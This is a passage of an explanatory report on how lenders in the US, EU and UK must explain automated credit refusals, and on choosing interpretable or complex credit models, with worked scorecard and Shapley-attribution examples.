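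### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how the notice rules apply to machine learning. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form, and said that they should give more detail when they rely on unusual data. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give a customer whose credit limit was cut because of what they bought.

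The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", although the CFPB is not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Consumers' lawyers may still cite them, and NCLC (2025) published advice on how.

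The withdrawal does not permit lenders to use models they cannot explain. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and the provisions they relied on remain in place. The official comments still require lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, and the warning about sample forms is in an appendix to the regulation (copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reposts federal rules, last checked in August 2026). For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick "insufficient credit references". When the form lacks the true reason, the lender should add it or tick "other" and explain.

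The loss is greater when lenders use unusual data. The 2023 circular gave consumers an official statement that a broad label may be too vague when the lender has examined their behaviour in detail. Without that statement, a lender can argue that "purchasing history" is as specific as "length of residence", though a court could still disagree.

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that if a lender cannot explain why an AI model refused someone, the model is not ready for use. Regulation B already requires something close to that, even after the withdrawal.

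### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can bring their own cases. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used an AI model in its lending. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's notices to refused applicants did not accurately give the principal reasons for the refusal.

The attorney general also alleged that the model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the applicant's college, and that a separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models, keep written controls over them and report to the attorney general's office. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the notices were unlawful. The case shows that a regulator can compare the reasons in a notice with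 the system that produced the refusal, and that a lender should be able to make the same comparison before a regulator does.

### What the July 2026 rule removed

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the change concerned discrimination. The regulation had recognised an "effects test", which allowed disparate impact claims even where the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test and stated that ECOA does not authorise such claims. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

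Suppose a lender gives points for years at the same address, and applicants born abroad lose more points as a result. Under the effects test, the lender might have had to show that the factor met a legitimate business need and that it could not reasonably meet that need as well in a less unequal way. The amended regulation permits the factor unless the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for national origin in order to favour or disadvantage people. Both before and after the change, the lender would give "length of residence" as the reason in the refusal notice.

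NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the provisions that the rule did not change. But an applicant who learns from a notice that they were denied because of their length of residence, and who suspects that this criterion disadvantages immigrants in general, can no longer use Regulation B to challenge it without evidence of intent to discriminate.

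Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders that disparate impact claims may remain available under state law and, for housing loans, under the federal Fair Housing Act. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. A lender that uses such records could face a claim in some states even if it meant no harm.

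The ECOA question may not be settled. The CFPB argues that the Act does not mention the effects of a lender's practices, and that the old test rested on congressional committee reports. NCLC replies that those reports told courts to follow the employment cases in which the test began, and that Congress amended the Act several times over 50 years without objecting to the test. Both arguments have some force, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows the test. Since the Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* judgment, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule.

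### What bank examiners look for

Supervisors also influence how well a bank can explain its decisions, because a bank that has tested and documented a model can more easily give true reasons. From 2011 the main American guidance was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in parallel. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it.

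OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance on how banks develop, test, monitor and control models, including those they buy from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

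The guidance still covers scorecards and gradient-boosted credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Better Markets objected in August 2026 that the agencies had left out these technologies just as firms were letting them make consequential decisions about people. The criticism is fair for a bank that lets an agent decide loan applications, but most automated lending still uses the kinds of model that the guidance covers.

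The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary products already in use. It names credit decisions and fraud detection among them, though it mainly targets generative and agentic systems.

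In the framework, OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, its power to act and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a basic program that refuses loans without human involvement may need closer control than a complex one that advises an underwriter.

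Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners can use it to ask better questions about human oversight, but it gives refused applicants no basis for demanding a review. Cooley reports that the OCC has deferred upcoming fair lending examinations, which may give examiners fewer chances to ask those questions.

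### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

EU law regulates automated refusals mainly through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

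The article has three exceptions. A lender can decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

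Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to such a decision to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The firm has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. An American applicant receives the reasons, or at least notice of a right to them, with the refusal. But under the GDPR, an applicant who does not know to ask may learn only in general terms that the firm makes automated decisions.

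Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. The first, case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a lender rejected her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

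In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This makes it harder for the bureau to refuse an explanation on the grounds that the lender made the decision. The lender could not provide one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. But a national court still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score, and applicants rarely have evidence of this.

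In the second judgment, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would meet that requirement.

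The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could write, "With the settled debt removed from your file, your score would have been 501 and we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. It contains more than the American notice, which would need to identify the debt but not its effect. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case.

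### Consumer loans that involve automated processing

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can argue that it does not apply if an employee approved the refusal. European data protection authorities accept that argument only if the employee's involvement was meaningful, meaning that the employee had the authority and competence to change the decision and considered the relevant information. The applicant cannot see whether the employee's involvement met this standard.

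The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national law from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold. Its Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then obtain human intervention from the lender, which includes three entitlements:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
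- an opportunity to express their own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

The lender must tell a consumer without delay that their credit application has been refused. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. If the refusal was based on a credit database, the consumer is entitled to the result of the search and the details of the database.

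Which of the two thresholds an application meets depends on how the lender decides it. If the lender's website refuses the 463-point applicant within seconds, both the GDPR safeguards and the directive apply. If a reviewer sees only "refuse" and clicks "agree", the directive applies and the GDPR safeguards probably do too, but the applicant may have to prove that the review was a formality. If an underwriter studies the whole file and treats the score as one consideration among several, the directive still applies but Article 22 probably does not. If an underwriter works from payslips and bank statements without any automated assessment, neither applies.

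A lender therefore gains little by adding a token reviewer to a consumer loan decision in the EU, because it would owe the explanation and the review anyway. The directive does not guarantee a different result, since whoever conducts the review may study the file carefully and refuse the loan again. It generally covers consumer credit of up to €100,000 and does not cover mortgages.

### The EU's AI Act

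The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 14 does not give refused applicants a right to appeal.

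Article 86 gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the firm using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The output need only be a basis for the decision, so the right still applies when a human is involved. But the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Consumer Credit Directive will usually provide it for ordinary consumer loans, so Article 86 is most useful for mortgages and other credit that the directive does not cover.

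The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Articles 14 and 86 would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged, although it would have delayed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. A lender should confirm the dates in the current text of Article 113, which governs when each part of the Act applies. The duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do not depend on these dates.

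### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision automatically, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

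A lender that makes a significant decision automatically must still give the applicant information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the lender must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

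The definition should cover a decision where the reviewer clicked "agree" without knowing what had lowered the score, but it would not cover one where an underwriter properly examined the file, even if the score weighed heavily. A British applicant whose file was properly examined has no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive's right to a review. They also cannot count on the SCHUFA judgment, because British courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them.

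Other British rules partly make up for this. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency, the British term for a credit bureau, must say so and identify the agency. The applicant can then obtain the file and have errors corrected. Any applicant can also request their personal data from the lender, which must normally provide it within a month. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in ways that customers can understand, but unlike American law, it does not entitle applicants to a list of the principal reasons for a refusal. An applicant can generally go to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the lender rejects their complaint or has not resolved it within eight weeks.

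The table compares the main rights of someone refused an ordinary consumer loan.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes an explanation | The lender | The lender, and a credit bureau if the lender draws strongly on its score | The lender |
| What triggers it | Any refusal, automated or not | Automated processing in the assessment (Consumer Credit Directive) or a solely automated decision (GDPR) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
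| What the applicant can learn | Specific principal reasons, but not how each factor counted | How the assessment worked and how it affected the decision | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved |
| If a credit bureau's data counted | The bureau's name, a free report and, if the lender used a score, the score and its key factors | The result of the search and details of the database | The agency's name and contact details |
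| When | Within 30 days of a completed application, or within 30 days of a request if the notice only mentions the right to reasons | Refusal and notice of rights without delay; explanation on request, normally within one month under the GDPR | Agency details with the refusal; normally one month for a data request |
| Right to a human review | No general federal right | Yes, if the assessment involved automated processing | Yes, if the decision lacked meaningful human involvement |

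## Choosing a credit model that can be explained

A lender that owes applicants the true reasons for its decisions has to be able to find them. How hard that is depends mostly on whether it chose an interpretable model or a more complex one with a post-hoc explanation attached to each decision. Complex models usually predict default somewhat better, but the people who build and study credit models disagree about how much better, and about whether the difference justifies a model that nobody can interpret.

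### How a scorecard gets its points

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, of which 9,000 were repaid and 1,000 went bad. An unsettled debt appeared in the files of 10% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. Scorecard builders turn such a comparison into a number, the weight of evidence. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, define it as

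weight of evidence = ln(share of repayers in the group ÷ share of defaulters in the group).

For people with an unsettled debt this is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.20), or −0.69. For people without one it is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80), or +0.12.

The weights in the logistic regression then allow for overlap between inputs. People with unsettled debts also tend to have high card balances, and counting both in full would penalise them twice for the same trouble. Say the weight for unsettled debts is 0.81. On the scale used for the £5,000 loan, where 40 points double the odds of repayment, an unsettled debt then costs 32 points and its absence earns 6. The refused applicant's score might add up like this:

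| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score (nine repayers to each defaulter) | 494 |
| Unsettled debt on file | −32 |
| Six years with the same employer | +12 |
| High card balances | −11 |
| Total | 463 |

Removing the debt changes −32 to +6 and raises the total to 501, above the cutoff of 483. A reviewer who saw this table, and not just the word "refuse", would know that the old creditor's letter settles the case.

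Scorecards are crude in that they usually sort numerical inputs into bands, so an applicant with 23 months in a job can get noticeably fewer points than one with 24.

### One curve for each input

An additive model keeps the sum but replaces the bands with curves:

log-odds of repayment = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(card balances) + f₃(time in job) + …

Each f is a curve that the software learns from past loans. The curve for card balances might stay flat until an applicant has used 30% of their limit and then fall steeply. The lender can print one chart per input, and an applicant's score is the sum of their heights on those charts. If the income curve has a strange dip at £40,000, anyone can see it on the chart and ask whether it reflects real behaviour or a few loans that happened to default.

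*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a popular interpretable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine. Like gradient boosting, it builds its predictions from many small trees, but each tree uses only one input. The software cycles through the inputs, adjusting each input's curve slightly, so their order hardly matters. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as missed payments and length of credit history, and the lender can inspect each pair on its own chart.

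Additive models suit the American refusal notice. The official comments on Regulation B describe comparing an applicant's points on each factor with an average, and an additive model without terms for pairs of factors gives exactly one contribution per factor. If the model includes such terms, the lender has to decide which of the two factors to name.

### Stopping a model from penalising a higher income

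Ordinary gradient-boosted trees can learn patterns that make no sense. Suppose few past borrowers earned between £60,000 and £62,000, and several of them happened to default. The model may then score an applicant on £61,000 below an otherwise identical applicant on £58,000. A monotonic constraint prevents this by fixing the direction in which an input can move the score.

Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* how common programs such as XGBoost enforce a monotonic constraint. When splitting borrowers by income, the software rejects any split that would give higher earners a higher estimated risk. It also limits the estimates further down the decision tree so that later splits cannot reverse the order. Koklev sets a direction only where economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data support it. A lender might constrain income and missed payments but leave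 the number of credit accounts free, since having many accounts can indicate either experience with credit or financial strain.

The guarantee that a higher income never lowers a score holds only if everything else stays the same. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job may still lose points for having just started it. A constrained model can also contain hundreds of trees, so it can still be hard to see how much a particular income helped. The lender will never have to cite a high income as a reason for a low score, but it still needs a post-hoc explanation.

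### The argument for a model people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. According to Koklev's summary, she argued that explanations of black-box models can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start.

A four-line explanation of a model with a thousand trees has to leave nearly everything out. An explanation that matched the model for every possible applicant would be about as complicated as the model. The short one will therefore be wrong for some applicants, and neither they nor the call centre can tell which ones. A refused applicant might spend a year paying down card balances when an old debt was the reason for the refusal. A scorecard avoids this problem because the explanation given to the applicant is the calculation itself.

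Rudin also argues that interpretable models often sacrifice little performance. A 2022 survey by Rudin and colleagues reviews several cases in which interpretable models matched or beat black boxes after their builders made good use of expert knowledge. Koklev notes that the survey is not specifically about credit, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites 2023 tests in which the Explainable Boosting Machine performed comparably to XGBoost.

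Reading the formula helps only if the inputs are also understandable. A two-line scorecard that relies heavily on a score bought from a credit bureau is easy to read, but most of the reasoning is in how the bureau calculated its score, which the scorecard doesn't show.

### The argument for a more accurate model

Defenders of complex models argue that a creditworthy person needs the loan more than a clear explanation of a refusal. A scorecard that deducts the same number of points for every missed payment cannot distinguish well between someone still in financial trouble and someone who has recovered, and it has little information to use when an applicant has almost no credit history.

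Many people have such files, though estimates vary. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) applies percentages from 2010 to the 2023 population and estimates that about 50 million American adults have no conventional credit score. *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the number who lack enough recent credit data at roughly 25 million.

Zhao and Cochran of FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests lending technology, built models from credit bureau records and tested them on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, supported the study. In one simulation, a lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of default was 3% or less. It approved 65.2% of applicants using logistic regression and 67.7% using XGBoost. With XGBoost, it also approved a smaller share of the people who later defaulted (11.2%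 compared with 12.4%).

Approval rates rose most for people with recent serious repayment trouble, from 8.5% with logistic regression to 13.1% with XGBoost. They hardly changed for people with no such trouble on file.

This supports the inclusion argument, but everyone in the sample had managed to open an account somewhere. The sample also contained only about 2,000 people without a conventional score, too few for Zhao and Cochran to report results for them. So the study shows that a complex model can find more good borrowers among people with damaged records, but leaves open whether it can do so among people with no records. In a letter to the US Treasury, FinRegLab itself warned that lenders may put more profitable customers first.

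### What a difference in accuracy means for applicants

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. This means that out of every hundred pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the neural network ranked about six more correctly.

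A rough calculation suggests that this difference matters more than it sounds. It assumes that the risk scores of repayers and defaulters each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the lender approves 70% of the 20,000 applicants. About 1,270 of the 14,000 loans would go bad with the logistic regression, compared with about 1,020 with the neural network. Alternatively, the lender could use the neural network to approve about 81% of applicants, with the same share of bad loans as under the logistic regression. Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, so these figures indicate only the scale of the difference.

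Alcarva also measured the disparate-impact ratio, which is a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. The study defines the group by ethnicity and socioeconomic position. The ratio was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the more accurate neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the group with the logistic regression and 35% with the neural network.

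The simpler model was hardly fair either, although it used no sensitive characteristics. A readable scorecard makes it easier to find which factors produce a gap, but does not close the gap.

Two remedies achieved most of that with a modest drop in AUC. Reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the credit model against a second model that predicts each person's group from the credit model's output, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, well above that of the plain logistic regression. A lender can use these methods only if it knows or can estimate which group past applicants belonged to.

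Complex models do not always widen such gaps. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation at the 3% cutoff, logistic regression approved 56.7% of Black and Hispanic consumers and 69.0% of white consumers. XGBoost approved 60.2% and 71.5%, so the ratio of the two groups' approval rates rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84. The two studies used different models, borrowers and groups, and a lender cannot assume that either result will hold for its own portfolio.

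### Why the accuracy gap is sometimes large and sometimes almost nil

The size of the advantage varies a great deal between comparisons.

| Comparison | Logistic regression | Complex model | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva: Southern European applications | 0.734 | 0.792 (neural network) | 0.058 |
| Kanziga and colleagues: Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 (XGBoost) | 0.056 |
| Zhao and Cochran: US credit bureau records | 0.865 | 0.883 (XGBoost) | 0.018 |
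| Zhao and Cochran: US credit score plus bank account data | 0.870 | 0.872 (XGBoost) | 0.002 |

The difference nearly vanishes in the last row, where both models received a conventional credit score and details of the money moving through people's accounts. The score had most likely already combined the bureau records in a useful way, which left fewer patterns for XGBoost to find. At the 3% cutoff, the logistic regression approved slightly more people (66.3% against 65.6%), but it also approved more who later defaulted.

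The performance gap between a simple model and a complex one also depends on how well the simple one is built. Comparing a hastily built scorecard with a carefully tuned neural network will show a bigger gap. For the bureau records, Zhao and Cochran built separate scorecards for five kinds of borrower, such as people with past bankruptcies, and adjusted them by hand. A missed payment could then count differently in each scorecard. Boosted trees allow for such differences automatically. Their XGBoost model for the same records had 1,414 trees, and they did not limit its inputs as strictly as many banks would.

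All four rows compare logistic regression with a model that is hard to interpret. None shows how much of the gain an additive model would have achieved, which is the comparison a lender most needs before giving up interpretability.

AUC also averages over every possible cutoff, while a lender uses one. At a 7% cutoff, closer to what a high-cost lender might accept, Zhao and Cochran's XGBoost model approved almost the same share of applicants as logistic regression (81.2% against 81.0%), but it approved 27% of future defaulters instead of 32%. At that kind of lender, a better model mainly reduces the number of loans made to people who could not have repaid them.

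### Getting some of both

Lenders with plenty of data can improve a credit model by adding monotonic constraints, with little loss of predictive performance. Koklev compared boosted trees with and without these constraints on five public datasets, ranging from 1,000 German loans to more than a million from the American platform Lending Club. On large datasets, the constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2%, for example from 0.800 to 0.7984. The loss reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs.

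Kanziga and colleagues tested a different compromise. A scorecard makes a first estimate, and boosted trees then learn to correct its errors. On the Taiwanese data the combination reached an AUC of 0.776, as good as XGBoost alone. For each borrower, the researchers calculate how much of the prediction comes from the readable part:

readable share = scorecard estimate ÷ (scorecard estimate + size of the correction).

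They label a prediction fully interpretable if the share is at least 0.9 and machine-driven if it is below 0.7. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese borrowers fell into the fully interpretable class, and 69.5% of those defaulted.

Under the formula, the same correction counts as more opaque for a safer borrower, an awkward property that the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the trees correct the scorecard's estimate of risk by six percentage points. If the scorecard's estimate was 60%, the readable share is 0.91 and the prediction counts as fully interpretable. If the estimate was 16%, as for the applicant with 463 points, the share is 0.73. For someone near the cutoff, the correction could decide the result.

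The researchers also used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to examine who gets opaque predictions. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to fall into the machine-driven class, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than the rest. The model was predicting who had a bank account, not who would default, and the formula probably explains part of these gaps because it gives a lower readable share to anyone with a low predicted chance of having an account. Still, a lender that uses a combined model should check whether some groups systematically get worse explanations.

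### Affirm's transformer

Affirm, an American company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, makes a separate credit decision for each purchase. Affirm (2026) told investors in May that it had built a transformer-based underwriting model and planned to move all its models to that design. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026), the model was in use at US checkouts by September. It learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. It approves some people whom earlier models declined, including people with no score from FICO, the main American credit-scoring company.

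The evidence that it works better comes from Affirm, whose president, Libor Michalek, said the experimental version was "already significantly outperforming" a conventional model released a month later. He was describing a chart of late payments against approvals and gave no percentages. The executives chose not to present AUC, which Michalek called hard to normalise. Any lender can easily approve more people, so testing the claim would require knowing how many of the newly approved customers repay.

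A change in data could also account for some of the new approvals. In January 2026 Affirm announced that it was adding bank balances and cash-flow trends to its decisions for some customers. Michalek said the transformer found new information in data the company already had, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the added data. Zhao and Cochran found that these two kinds of change can have opposite effects. For people on low to moderate incomes, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised approvals at the 3% cutoff from 40.3% to 43.0%, while adding bank account data to the logistic regression lowered them to 38.5%.

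Affirm has good reasons to favour a complex model. It has 2.3 billion repayments to learn from, and its loans are short, so it finds out quickly when a model is wrong. But a model that depends on the order of events is hard to explain. If opening a new card and then missing a payment is worse than the reverse, neither event alone is the reason for a refusal. Michalek also said that for travel purchases, the time until the trip compared with the length of the loan is a "huge signal" of repayment, and if this leads to a refusal, the notice has to say so.

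### When each kind of model makes sense

The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed held that a system must be accurate and compliant before its transparency matters. A lender can apply the same standard by building a scorecard carefully, along with an additive model and a constrained boosted model, and testing each on loans made after those used for training. It should compare the models at its own cutoff, and separately for the groups of applicants it is most likely to misjudge.

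The lender can then estimate how much the difference in accuracy is worth. In the loan example, the lender earned £400 on a repaid loan and lost £3,000 on a bad one, so replacing one defaulter with one repayer is worth £3,400. At those rates, the 250 defaults avoided in the rough calculation for the Southern European lender would be worth about £850,000. If the gap in AUC were 0.002 instead of 0.058, the lender would avoid about nine defaults, worth about £30,000, and producing and checking explanations could easily cost that much.

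An interpretable model is the better choice when:

- the gap at the lender's cutoff is small, as it often will be if the inputs already include a good credit score;
- the lender has only a few thousand past loans, so a complex model may learn accidents of the data;
- staff have to discuss individual decisions with applicants or correct them by hand;
- a vendor supplies the complex model and will not let the lender examine it.

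A complex model is easier to justify when it approves substantially more people who repay, or far fewer who default, than an additive model can. The lender also needs enough data to confirm the gain on later applicants, and a tested way to give accurate reasons for the complex model's decisions. Without such reasons, an American lender could not lawfully use the model to refuse anyone credit.

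## Working out the reasons for a refusal and checking that they are true

With a scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. For the applicant with 463 points, the unsettled debt lowered the score by 38 points, and would have done so whatever else was in the file. In a gradient-boosted model, the size of that reduction can depend on the rest of the file. If the applicant lost some points only because two problems occurred together, the lender has to decide how many to attribute to each.

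### Dividing the lost points

Suppose a lender refuses applicants who score below 600 and compares them with a reference applicant who scores 640. Its model deducts 20 points for high card use (balances close to the card limits), 15 for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. It deducts a further 12 for high card use and a missed payment together, because past borrowers with both problems defaulted more often than the separate deductions would imply. An applicant with all three problems loses 57 points, scores 583 and is refused.

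The extra 12 points come from the combination of card use and the missed payment. One way to divide them is to start with the reference applicant, switch one input at a time to the refused applicant's value, and record how many points each switch takes off the score. These amounts depend on the order of the switches, so the lender averages each input's amount over every possible order.

| Order of switching | Card use | Missed payment | Short history |
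|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, missed payment, history | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Card use, history, missed payment | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| History, card use, missed payment | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Missed payment, card use, history | 32 | 15 | 10 |
| Missed payment, history, card use | 32 | 15 | 10 |
| History, missed payment, card use | 32 | 15 | 10 |
| Average | 26 | 21 | 10 |

The extra 12 points go to whichever of the two linked problems comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 6 extra points. The averages add up to the 57 lost points, and card use is the leading reason.

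These averages are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. They are a form of feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a result. The version in the table is called baseline Shapley because inputs that have not yet been switched keep the values of one reference applicant, the baseline. For n inputs, the share of input j is

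share of j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ loss(S and j) − loss(S) ].

S is a set of inputs that does not include j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and loss(S) is the number of points lost when only the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values. The sum runs over every such S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For card use, the formula gives ⅓ × 20 + ⅙ × 32 + ⅙ × 20 + ⅓ × 32 = 26.

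Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed this method for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They say its main advantage is that it is easy to compute, because the lender only has to run its model on combinations of two applicants' data. Three inputs need 8 runs and twenty need about a million, which they consider manageable. If the model is additive, the method gives the same answer as subtraction.

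They reject LIME, a popular alternative that approximates the model near the refused applicant with a straight-line formula. If the nearest approved applicant is far away, the formula may not match the model there, so it cannot reliably explain why one applicant was refused and the other approved.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The shares 26, 21 and 10 are parts of the gap between this applicant's score and the higher score of someone with none of the three problems. The lender could have picked a different approved applicant for the comparison. The model, the cutoff and the refused applicant are the same in every row of this table.

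| Problems the approved applicant has | Approved applicant's score | Card use | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 26 | 21 | 10 |
| High card use | 620 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| High card use and short history | 610 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Missed payment and short history | 615 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

A problem that both applicants have gets no share, because switching it doesn't change the score. In the comparison with the approved applicant who scored 620 points, the gap is 37 points and the missed payment becomes the leading reason. It receives all 12 joint points because both applicants have high card use.

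That comparison produces a worse notice because it leaves out card use. If this applicant had paid down their cards and changed nothing else, they would have scored 615 and been approved. Comparing them with each of the two applicants closest to the cutoff gives opposite answers. Each answer names only one reason and omits another problem that, if fixed, would also have led to approval. A lender can avoid much of this by using many approved applicants with different weaknesses and averaging the shares.

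In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, a J.P. Morgan study, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue for choosing a separate comparison group for each applicant. Common software compares everyone with the same group, often the data used to train the model. That group includes people who were themselves refused, so an input that counts against an applicant can look favourable by comparison. Even a group of only approved applicants may consist mostly of homeowners with long credit histories, and comparing a young tenant with them explains little about the tenant's refusal. Albini and colleagues instead use the 100 approved cases most similar to the applicant. This makes the comparison more relevant, but similar people tend to share weaknesses, and the explanation leaves out those the applicant has in common with the group.

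Nair and colleagues list several possible references, including the best value of every input, the median and the nearest point at which the model would approve. Both they and the official comments on Regulation B leave the choice to the lender.

### How often the comparison group changes the leading reason

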